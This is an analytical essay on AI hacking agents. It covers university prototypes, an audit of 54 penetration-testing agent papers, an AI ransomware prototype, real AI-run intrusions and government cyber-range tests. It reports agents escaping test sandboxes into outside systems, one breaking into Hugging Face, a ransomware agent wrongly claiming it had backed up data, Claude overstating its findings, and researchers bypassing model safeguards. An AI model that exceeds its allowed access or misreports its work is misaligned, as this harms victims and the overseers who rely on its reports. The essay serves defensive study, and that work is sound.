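Attack agents are more useful where people have already done the basics of security. They are most useful to software makers, because one fix can protect millions of customers. They can also show whether a defence works in practice. The NCSC sees a role for them too, and Futurescot describes its vision of "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain attacks. But the NCSC is cautious about how soon this will be possible, and its *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. A defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network causes the same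 kind of disruption as an attack.

Zhuo and colleagues make a good case that attack agents belong among the defences, but their case for prioritising them is much weaker. The money and staff for building the agents might do more good if they went to the maintainers of projects like cURL, and the paper does not compare the two options.

### Whether the programme creates what could leak

The expert hacking agents that such a programme produces would be worth stealing. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misuse and leakage, and their containment rules would make a leak less likely than open publication would. But they also argue that restricting access to commercial models cannot work for long, because restricted models can leak and other people can copy or rebuild them. The same argument applies to an agent in a cyber range. Agents can also escape without being stolen. Happe and colleagues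 recount that agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic have broken out of their sandboxes and into other organisations' systems.

The governance section also focuses on the agents and barely covers the knowledge behind them. Researchers usually publish their benchmarks and training methods, and either could help an outsider build an equivalent agent without stealing anything. Happe and colleagues come closer to addressing this problem. They suggest that review boards assess the proliferation risk of a new offensive model before its developers publish it, that conferences and journals require an assessment of possible misuse, and that providers check the identity of people who use such models.

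Zhuo and colleagues' best reply is that abstaining has risks too. Other people are developing the same abilities, and defenders who refuse to study them will have to learn from successful attacks. Zhuo and colleagues write that containing the risks "requires mastering them in controlled settings before adversaries do". If they are right, a leak would give attackers earlier access to abilities they would have gained anyway, and defenders would have had at least some time to prepare.

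The strength of this reply depends on how quickly defenders act, as the invented exposure windows illustrate. The window was six months with no research, three with contained research and eight with open publication. If a leak is as bad as open publication and has probability *q*, the average window under contained research is 3 + 5*q* months, so the programme shortens the average window if *q* is below 60%. That leaves plenty of room for error, but it assumes that the lessons make defenders ready four months sooner. If slow patching and thin staffing reduce the gain to a month and a half, the average window becomes 5.5 + 5*q* months, and the programme helps only if the chance of a leak is below 10%.

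The benefits and dangers of such an agent tend to grow together. Defenders can learn the most from an agent far more capable than anything attackers have, but that agent would also do the most harm if they lost control of it. Losing an agent no better than the free models would do little harm, but defenders could learn the same things from the free models. The proposal therefore makes the most sense where findings quickly become fixes, as at a large software maker with automatic updates. It makes the least sense where the findings would stay in a report, unfixed, while the agent remained in the test range.

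## University hacking agents and what their papers give defenders

Zhuo and colleagues want hacking agents kept in locked test ranges, but many university researchers publish theirs. Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito of TU Wien, a technical university in Vienna, have built such agents since 2023 and released the code. They have also audited how other researchers justify such work, and have become less confident in their own original justification.

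### From one machine to a company network

Their 2023 paper, *Getting pwn'd by AI*, described a program that prompted a language model for a command, ran it on a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine, returned the output to the model, and repeated this until the model had administrator rights. Happe's January 2026 talk, *LLMs for Offensive Security*, gives the results of a follow-up on 12 such machines. GPT-4-Turbo succeeded on 66% of them at a cost of about $13, while a professional succeeded on 75% at a cost of $53 to $159. GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded on 25%, and the smallest open-weight model failed on all of them.

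Cochise followed in February 2025 and attacked a whole network. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025), the agent starts inside the organisation, because professional testers often assume that an intruder will get in eventually. The target was Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a public practice network for human testers. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across an organisation, and ransomware gangs often attack it. GOAD has five Windows servers in three domains, or separately administered parts of the network, and imitates the activity of ordinary users.

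In Cochise, a planner keeps track of the whole attack and chooses the next task, and an executor carries out that task and reports back. The first study used OpenAI's o1 as the planner and GPT-4o as the executor. Each of six runs, lasting up to two hours, took over at least one account, with an average of 1.8 accounts per run and an average cost of $17.47 per account. Happe and Cito compare this with the $100 to $300 an hour that testing companies charge, though those companies also explain what is wrong and how to fix it. In later tests, four other model set-ups each averaged less than one account per run.

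About 36% of the agent's commands were invalid. But experts who reviewed the logs noticed that, unlike conventional scanners, it read ordinary documents on shared drives to look for passwords it could use elsewhere. This is a warning to organisations that leave passwords in old files, since searching those files used to be tedious work for a person. An intrusion alarm could also look for bursts of malformed commands, but newer models will probably produce fewer of them.

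In a replication report on the study, Happe and Cito (2026) say they wanted to measure what the models could do, find out whether small companies and charities could afford automated testing, and alert model makers so that they would add safeguards. The original paper also mentions preparing defenders for automated attackers, but the group mostly emphasises cheaper testing. *LLM Agents for Offensive Security*, the project page of netidee, which funds Happe's doctoral work, says of professional testers: "The more testing they can do, the safer all of us will get."

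Happe and Cito released the code, the logs and their analysis under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. In their ethics statement, they appeal to a consensus among security professionals and assert that "open security tooling ultimately enhances collective cybersecurity". The statement contains no evidence for this, and Litvak found very little when reviewing the same debate over older tools.

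### A newer model in the same framework

Happe and Cito designed Cochise so that users could easily change the model. Anyone who downloaded it in 2025 could upgrade it as soon as a better model came out.

In December 2025, Happe tried a newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The agent took over two of the three domains for one or two euros. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) then reported five runs each with Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each model took over at least one domain in every run and all three in three of its five runs.

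| Model set-up | Accounts taken over per hour | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|
| o1 with GPT-4o (2025) | about 0.9 | $17.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2026) | 15.8 | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 37.8 | $0.74 |

Happe and colleagues report a 16- to 25-fold improvement for Cochise, but they state no baseline, and the paper they cite for the figure does not contain it. In the table's results, Gemini 3 Flash took over accounts about 17 times as fast as the 2025 set-up, which is within that range, but Claude Opus 4.7 was about 41 times as fast, which is far above it. The range may therefore come from a different model or a different measure.

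These gains didn't come from the model alone, because Happe also changed how the framework stored knowledge and updated its plan before the December test. The number of captured accounts can also rise sharply, since an agent that takes over a domain can get many at once. And GOAD is public, so newer models may have been trained on solutions to it. Happe and Cito looked for signs of this in the 2025 logs and found none. Happe thought the December logs looked reasonable but acknowledged that the result might be over-fitted. Even if these factors explain half of the gain, an agent that used to capture an account or two now regularly takes over whole domains.

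This badly undermines the argument that a prototype is too weak to misuse. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) found that argument in the papers on three of 15 prototypes, including Happe and Cito's own *LLMs as Hackers*. Another was Incalmo, an agent that at least partly succeeded in 9 of 10 simulated networks and fully succeeded in 5. The Incalmo paper's ethics section still played down the danger because the agent had only five exploits.

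In the 2026 paper, Happe and Cito call the improvement in off-the-shelf models "especially concerning", but they also released the new version of Cochise. They argue that its offensive ability comes from the models, that model providers increasingly restrict access, and that criminals usually take existing tools instead of building their own.

The first argument is fairly strong. The new version has only 630 lines of code, so a competent programmer could write something similar. The argument about criminals is weaker, because Cochise is itself an existing tool once published, and attackers used an openly available testing tool in the ARTEX intrusions. The argument about providers conflicts with Happe and Cito's own audit, in which they advise defenders not to rely on safeguards built into models. Identity checks on users might work better than a model's refusals, but they can't control the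 use of open-weight models.

Other researchers can also improve a published design. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) presents a new framework designed to address limitations that Happe and Cito had reported in Cochise, such as pursuing dead ends and losing information between planner and executor. The framework also restricts destructive actions, and the model cannot change these restrictions. They protect the network during an honest test, but an attacker with the source code can often remove them.

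### Why agents are harder to contain than older tools

Happe and Cito worked with Jasmin Wachter of the University of Klagenfurt to try to explain how agents differ from older hacking tools. They argue that an agent's behaviour, impact and users are all hard to predict.

A conventional scanner follows fixed rules and mostly gives the same output each time, but a hacking agent may act differently on each run, and the model may make up its explanation of an action afterwards. The agent's impact is open-ended because it pursues a general goal with many tools, whereas a traditional exploit targets one flaw. Its users are hard to predict because people can now operate it without the years of training that used to teach testers both the skills and ethics of the work.

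Older tools had some of these properties. Fuzzers, which feed programs unexpected input to find flaws, are unpredictable in what they discover, but they only produce a list of findings. A network scanner can do unpredictable damage in a power plant, but few people have the access to run one there. Metasploit had many users but a limited set of exploits. In each case, one limit made up for the lack of another. Happe and colleagues think agents are new because all three limits weaken together.

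The argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how much each limit has weakened. The limit on users has probably weakened least for the hardest targets, since an untrained person may not recognise when an agent has failed or set off an alarm. Still, the argument shows why a safety review at release is less useful for an agent than for a scanner, whose behaviour stays much the same until someone changes its code.

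Happe and colleagues imagine a toolmaker who builds in the best available safeguards, and a user who then swaps in a stronger model that gets around them. They doubt that the toolmaker is culpable if nobody could have foreseen this. Fewer toolmakers can use that defence as time passes, because Cochise has made this kind of improvement easy to foresee.

### Withholding the prompts or releasing everything

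In 2024, by contrast, Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois withheld the prompts and detailed steps for their hacking agents from the public, offering material only on request. The agents attacked websites and exploited both known flaws and zero-days. The researchers argued that people in security research commonly describe a method without giving working instructions, so that defenders have time to respond. In a passage that Happe and Cito quote, they conclude that "the potential downsides of a public release outweigh the benefits".

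In 2025, Happe and Cito thought researchers should disclose specific flaws privately but could release general agents like any other testing tool. They considered keeping a person in charge of dangerous actions a better precaution than secrecy. A year later, Happe and colleagues accepted that human approval only prevents accidents, because a criminal can approve every attack. They now recommend that researchers put the attacking parts of such systems behind access controls.

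The Illinois group's secrecy probably delayed attackers for only a limited time. Anyone could still learn from the papers that such agents worked, and Happe and Cito note that researchers replaced elaborate frameworks with simpler ones as models improved. But the secrecy probably did little harm to defenders, since it is hard to see what most of them would have done with the prompts.

Withholding code and prompts did more harm to other researchers, and reproducibility is the best argument for open release. Without them, nobody can check whether an agent performed as reported, or whether the model or the framework was responsible for the results. Happe and Cito quote the Cybench benchmark's developers, who argue that publishing code doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce a result, but withholding it can make reproduction impossible. Cochise's published logs also let people study attacks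 without running GOAD, which needs at least 32 to 48 gigabytes of memory and about 190 gigabytes of storage.

Helping organisations that cannot afford a professional test may justify releasing a finished product such as ARTEMIS, but it does little to justify releasing a research framework such as Cochise. The Gemini version of Cochise costs only $1.75 an hour to run, but a small charity would also need someone to set it up, keep it from crashing servers or locking employees out, and fix whatever it found. Happe and Cito also say that they did not release the 2026 version as an operational tool for testers.

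Restrictions can also hurt defenders. When an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face wanted to investigate with an Anthropic model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. According to Happe and colleagues, Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. This is a good reason to make capable models available to defenders in an emergency. The incident is less relevant to research prototypes, because few organisations would use them to investigate a break-in.

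### An audit of 54 papers

The June 2025 version of Happe and Cito's audit covered 15 prototypes, and the 2026 version covers 54 papers on agents for penetration testing. Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers in Scopus, a database of published research. The other 19 were preprints missing from Scopus, which they found by following citations of two early papers, their own *Getting pwn'd by AI* and another team's *PentestGPT*.

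They coded each paper on eleven dimensions, including whether it had an ethics section, named the people affected, weighed harms against benefits and recognised dual use. Other dimensions covered protection of the test lab, ethics boards, disclosure of new flaws and of bypassed model safeguards, release of code and prompts, and advice to defenders. On most dimensions a paper could score explicit, partial, absent or not applicable. General advice to harden systems, for example, scored only partial for advice to defenders.

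| What the paper reports | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Shortage of testers or wider access to testing as a motive | 72% |
| Preparing defenders as a motive | 15% |
| Protection of the researchers' own test lab | 91% |
| Recognition of dual use | 57% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 15% |
| Advice to defenders specific to language models | 7% |
| Public release of the code | 39% |

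Preparing defenders is a much rarer motive for building these agents than the debate suggests. In the 2025 version of the audit, 60% of the prototypes were justified this way, and Happe and colleagues still cited the audit in July 2026 when they called it the main motive. That earlier sample was small and leaned towards well-known projects, which may have discussed ethics more. Of its 15 prototypes, 13 at least mentioned ethics. In both versions, the usual reason for building these agents is that human testing is scarce and expensive.

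Researchers protected themselves much better than they protected anyone else. Only eight papers reported a concrete measure against misuse. Four withheld code or prompts explicitly for safety. Another four gave defenders specific advice, and the audit includes the journal version of the first Cochise study among them. Half of all the papers released neither code nor prompts, but most of those gave no safety reason. The researchers may not have got round to it or may have had commercial plans.

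Happe and Cito also try a more generous count, in which 70% of the papers have a countermeasure. It assumes that every team that kept its code private did so to prevent misuse, and it accepts general security advice as a countermeasure. That seems too generous, but it shows how much the result depends on what counts as a countermeasure.

The 7% figure may understate how helpful the field is. Most of the agents used known attacks, and only one paper reported new vulnerabilities, so ordinary precautions may be the right response. In netidee's *LLM Agents for Offensive Security*, an April 2026 blog post, Happe advises defenders to patch systems, control access, keep logs and segment networks. But if a paper can add only that advice, it gives defenders little reason to need the agent.

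Researchers described getting around a model's safeguards in nine papers, but none of them reported the bypass to the provider. Security researchers would normally tell a software company about a comparable flaw. Happe and Cito suggest that researchers see bypasses as a routine part of the work, and they call for a common procedure for reporting them. Such reports could help defenders more than general advice does, because a provider can act on them for all its users.

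The audit covers only what papers report, so it may have missed teams that privately warned a provider or consulted an ethics board. One author did most of the coding. Two AI models also coded the papers as a check, and the authors reviewed disagreements. The TU Wien group also assessed its own work, since it wrote five of the 54 papers. These limits matter most for judgements such as whether advice is specific enough, and much less for whether a paper released its code.

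### The 2026 conference rules

Most of the papers predate the ethics rules that six leading security conferences set for 2026. The six are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and its European counterpart, ACM CCS, AsiaCCS and NDSS. Their requirements differ, but Happe and Cito combine them into seven items:

- a titled ethics section
- an analysis of who is affected
- a weighing of benefits and harms
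- mitigations, or an account of the harms that remain
- a discussion of possible misuse
- review by an ethics board where people or outside systems are involved
- coordinated disclosure of any new vulnerabilities

Most of the 54 papers would not have met the rules of USENIX Security and the IEEE symposium, which strictly require a titled ethics section. Only 37% had one. Researchers weighed harms against benefits and explained their decision to go ahead in just 7% of the papers.

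Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will get researchers who recognise possible misuse to do something about it. Authors can satisfy most of the items by describing the people affected and the possible harms. The items that require action often don't apply. An agent that attacks an isolated lab with no human participants usually needs no ethics review, and one that uses known attacks has no new flaw to disclose. Cochise fits this description closely because it attacks GOAD, a practice network with simulated users and deliberate weaknesses. A paper on Cochise could therefore comply without changing anything about the agent's release.

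The rules could still do some good. Some teams may reconsider a decision if they have to write it down, and reviewers can't object to a weak justification unless the paper contains one. The audit offers limited support for this. Among papers that recognised dual use, 52% gave defenders at least general advice, compared with 9% of the others. But careful researchers may be more likely both to recognise dual use and to advise defenders, and the difference was not statistically significant for concrete countermeasures.

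Happe and Cito want conferences to ask authors what defenders can do about the tool and how they decided what to release. They would also require authors to report bypassed safeguards to model providers, and to involve an ethics board whenever an agent can reach its target over the public internet, since the agent might attack someone else by accident. Their checklist also has authors consider how future models could change the danger. Authors would have to guess, but even a rough guess would make it harder to justify a release on the grounds that the prototype is weak today.

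## An AI ransomware prototype and the attacks that followed

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model could run such an attack from inspecting the machine to writing the ransom note, with no person involved after the launch. Within a year, investigators had described two real operations in which a language model carried out most of the tasks. We can therefore check what the researchers got right and whether their work helped anyone.

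### The New York University prototype

The researchers, at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, said they wanted to raise awareness and help people develop defences before criminals used such attacks. Most builders of penetration testing agents can also say that they are making security tests cheaper. Ransomware has no such benefit, so preparation is almost the only justification for this prototype.

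The researchers ran the prototype in an isolated lab on a Windows PC, a company server and a small industrial controller. For each machine they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files, each with ten sensitive files and the rest harmless. The prototype used one of two open-weight OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B or the larger GPT-OSS-120B, to carry out the attack.

Both models found about 98% of the files. The smaller one picked out 63% of the sensitive files and the larger one 69%. They did much worse on the industrial controller (38% and 48%), perhaps because a configuration file can be vital to a machine without looking private. In all but one run, they chose the one form of attack that the researchers thought suited the machine, which was theft for the personal computer, encryption for the server and destruction for the controller.

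| Form of attack | Success with the smaller model | Success with the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing files | 50% | 70% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 90% |
| Destroying files | 90% | 100% |

Every run also produced a ransom note, which typically addressed the victim and listed the sensitive files. The larger model often refused to read out private data, which made some notes less personal but did not stop the attack. The smaller model made encryption mistakes in seven of eight successful runs. Raz and colleagues thought a criminal could work around most of these mistakes, but warned that a few might make files unrecoverable.

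They estimated that an attack would cost about $0.70 with a commercial model and almost nothing with a small open-weight one. Like Zhuo and colleagues, they concluded that small victims would become worth attacking.

The experiment left out much of what makes real ransomware attacks difficult. It tested the end of an attack, starting on a machine that the attacker had already broken into. The program did not spread to other machines, gain extra privileges, hide from security software or negotiate a payment.

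The prototype may be hard for defenders to detect because the models wrote different code every time, which weakens alarms that look for known code. In one closely monitored run on the server, the attack encrypted nine files and caused none of the bursts of disk and processor activity that often reveal ransomware. Raz and colleagues attribute this to the model's choice of only the most valuable files, but almost any program would avoid such bursts while encrypting so few. The result doesn't show that an attack on a whole company would avoid them too.

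They advised organisations to monitor access to sensitive files, plant decoy files as traps, and restrict which language models their machines can contact. They also asked model developers to get better at detecting abuse. This advice is more specific than that in most of the papers Happe and Cito audited.

### PromptLock

In late August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced "the first known AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files, but had not seen PromptLock in any real attack. It said from the start that the malware was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. On 3 September ESET added that the New York researchers had contacted it and that their prototype closely resembled the samples.

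A university spokesperson confirmed the mix-up to Tom's Hardware, as reported in *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the research team had uploaded the prototype. The paper states that the team released no usable ransomware samples. Both statements can be true, since the program does not work outside the lab, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*. Still, the upload gave security companies the prototype without explaining what it was.

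The mistake did little direct harm, but it matters for the claim that attackers will use AI anyway. For several days, a research project looked like evidence that criminals had already built AI ransomware. ESET's corrected page still calls the samples the first known case, so a reader who counts cases from headlines could cite the project as proof that offensive research is needed.

Infosecurity Magazine covered PromptLock together with better evidence, a report on real misuse of Anthropic's Claude models. In one operation, Claude made tactical decisions during the attack and wrote customised ransom demands. In another, a criminal used Claude to develop and distribute several kinds of ransomware. Some of what the New York researchers warned about was therefore already happening when their paper came out.

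### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic said it detected the first of the two larger operations within weeks, in mid-September. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China's Foreign Ministry said the country does not support hacking. According to the report, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

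Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to breaking in or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Lin and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in ARTEMIS.

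Several security specialists doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as reported. The researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

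Tentler's doubt looks weaker now that newer models have completed long simulated attacks, but what a model could do in April 2026 is not evidence of what Claude did in September 2025. Anthropic inferred the percentage from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and its report includes no logs that outsiders could check. The percentage also measures effort rather than control, since someone who spends ten minutes deciding whom to attack and what to steal is still in charge of the operation. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods, likewise describes the campaign as human operators using AI agents to automate their work.

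As in the prototype, a model explored systems, judged which data was valuable and adapted to what it found. But the differences were large. The campaign's aim was spying, and Claude did much of the breaking in, a step the New York experiment had skipped. The attackers also used a commercial model, while Raz and colleagues had tested only open-weight ones, partly because commercial providers block ransomware requests and suspend accounts. Claude's safeguards did not stop the group at first, but Anthropic could see the activity and ban the accounts, which no developer can do when a model runs on the attacker's own computer.

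### JadePuffer

JadePuffer was much closer to the prototype. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report for the cloud security company Sysdig, presented it on 1 July as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from end to end. The agent entered through an internet-facing server with a known flaw, collected passwords and keys, and attacked a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note.

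Clark's evidence that a model was at work is fairly strong. The agent issued more than 600 distinct pieces of code, many with comments explaining the reason for each step. People rarely write such comments in code they will use once. After one failed login, the agent identified the likely cause and sent a working correction 31 seconds later. It also acted on plain-language text in the target system that an ordinary scanner would not have interpreted.

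According to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, Clark later clarified that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim. Happe and colleagues call JadePuffer a ransomware operation "performed entirely by an LLM", which is accurate for the break-in and the destruction but not for the planning. By August the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) was calling it only "one of the first documented cases".

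Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, objected that many accounts had overlooked the person behind the agent. In comments reported in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Walton described an apparent amateur who had not made sure the decryption key was saved and had not supplied their own Bitcoin address. The address in the ransom note is a common example in programming documentation, so the model may have copied it from its training data. But it is also a working wallet, and Clark could not rule out that the operator controlled it.

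Walton's account supports Clark's main worry, that ransomware no longer requires much skill. Even if the operator was an amateur, the attack destroyed a company's production databases. The incompetence made the attack worse for the victim, because nobody could restore the encrypted records even if the company paid. The agent also wrote in its comments that it had backed up the data elsewhere, but Clark found no evidence of this.

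| | Prototype | Espionage campaign | JadePuffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Theft, encryption or destruction | Spying | Ransom, with mass deletion |
| Way in | Assumed | Claude found and exploited flaws | Known flaw, plus database credentials |
| Human role after the start | None | Approved important steps | None reported |
| Model | Open-weight | Commercial | Not identified |
| Visibility | Very quiet in one monitored run | Sustained activity triggered detection | Hundreds of commented pieces of code, whole databases deleted |

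Raz and colleagues correctly anticipated the general form of JadePuffer, in which a model chose valuable data, wrote its own code, attacked and demanded money. They were also right that a model's mistakes could leave files unrecoverable, though in JadePuffer the cause was an unsaved key rather than faulty encryption. They were less accurate in expecting quiet attacks, since JadePuffer's agent habitually explained itself. Clark sees this habit as a new opportunity for detection, at least until attackers learn to suppress it.

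Later ransomware attacks have not all been fully automated either. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes an attack in which a human operator did some parts and an AI agent did others. It was the first such case that the security company Bitdefender had investigated.

### Prediction without preparation

A prediction is correct if an attack happens roughly as described, but it prepares defenders only if someone makes a change because of it before the attack, and that change works against the attack that actually comes. A correct prediction that nobody acts on therefore does not shorten the exposure window.

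*Ransomware 3.0* advises restricting which language models an organisation's machines can contact. This makes sense if the malicious program calls a model from the victim's computer, as the prototype did. In both later operations the model seems to have worked from the attackers' side, so there would have been no such traffic to block. The paper's other suggestion, decoys, looks more useful, since both agents searched for passwords and valuable data and might have triggered an alert by touching a planted file. But decoys are much older than language models, and they help only if the response is fast. Roey Eliyahu of Salt Security told ITPro that an agent like JadePuffer leaves seconds, not hours, between the first warning and serious damage.

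The advice most relevant to the espionage campaign was that model developers should get better at detecting abuse. Anthropic improved its detection of cyberattacks and began work on an early-warning system, but in response to the campaign itself. The New York paper had come out only weeks before Anthropic noticed the intruders, too little time for most defenders to act on it.

JadePuffer's victim had about ten months to prepare after the prototype appeared. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the attack began with an exposed system that already had a fix available. On the database server, the agent tried to exploit a flaw from 2021 and a default security key that had been public since 2020. Installing updates, changing the key and taking the database off the internet would have removed most of the agent's opportunities, and this advice was older than the prototype.

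The clearest defensive change connected to the prototype came from ESET, whose page lists the names under which it detects seven PromptLock samples. This mainly protects customers from a research program that does not work outside the lab. Other organisations may have adjusted their alarms after reading the paper without saying so, since companies seldom publish their reasons for such changes. The public accounts of the two attacks do not mention any organisation that did.

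They do not show that the research helped the attackers either. The reports by Anthropic and Clark do not mention the New York paper or give any evidence on whether the attackers had read it. The short interval makes it unlikely that the espionage group built its system from the paper. JadePuffer's operator had time to read the paper, which contains a good deal of technical detail, but could easily have got a similar idea elsewhere. The resemblance between the two attacks is too general to show whether the idea came from the paper.

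Reports on real attacks can also alert readers to a threat without helping them prepare for it. Critics of Anthropic's report complained that it had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has broken into their systems. One security consultant quoted by The Stack rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". Clark's report on JadePuffer included such traces and listed specific settings to change, so a company running the same software could act on it that day. The traces will go out of date as the operator changes tools, and Sysdig has already documented the operator's return with ransomware designed to destroy trained AI models. The recommended fixes should last longer because they close the weaknesses to any attacker, human or automated.

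## Government and company tests of hacking ability: warnings and accidents

Sysdig could publish its advice on JadePuffer only after the agent had destroyed a company's databases. Governments and AI companies try to learn about such attacks before they happen by having models attack networks built for testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, and in 2026 its results contributed to official warnings. That summer, models being tested at AISI and several AI companies reached systems whose owners had not agreed to take part.

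### From puzzles to simulated networks

AISI began by questioning chatbots, then moved to capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The easiest need only the skills of, say, a data analyst, while the hardest typically need ten or more years of security experience. But each task tests one skill, and a real intruder has to combine many. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, added that the tasks are unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring.

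AISI therefore built cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack that Mosk mentions, set on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview kept getting further as it used more tokens, so its score depends partly on the limit AISI chose.

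Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network around the industrial equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself. In May a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had passed that range before, according to The Decoder.

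Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-defended network because they had no active defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Many of the firms Murphy and Stone worry about have such networks, and an attack that sets off alarms can still succeed at a company where nobody monitors them.

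### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. It follows many recommended security practices and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has no deliberately planted route for the attacker. Unlike The Last Ones, it was therefore not guaranteed to have a solution.

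OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the UK's hardest cyber test in all 12 runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Range | Model | Complete solutions | Budget or median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 100 million tokens |
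| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not stated |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 finished runs | $429 and 42.6 hours |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 and 15.4 hours |

Twelve runs are enough to show that the success was not luck, since a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

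AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same results from the released versions. The range also had no security team watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The error makes the times and costs less reliable as estimates for a real network. The lack of a security team is a bigger limitation, because a competent team would have many chances to notice 15 hours of activity.

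The jump from no solutions to a perfect score probably exaggerates how much the models improved. The gains were large but looked much less sudden when the security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category.

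One reason may be that a long attack fails if any essential step fails. If a model gets one try at each step of a 32-step attack and succeeds 90% of the time per step, it completes the whole attack only 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack 72% of the time. Real agents can retry, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a modest improvement at each step can turn almost certain failure into likely success. Defenders who want early warning should watch the average number of steps completed as well as the number of complete solutions. Before Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 had never done so, but it was already getting halfway.

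### From scores to official warnings

The April results prompted international warnings, according to AISI, which says that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said, as quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

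AISI also tried to estimate how many months defenders had. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones, which developers can monitor and withdraw. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models released about four months earlier, and on The Last Ones it matched those released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6.

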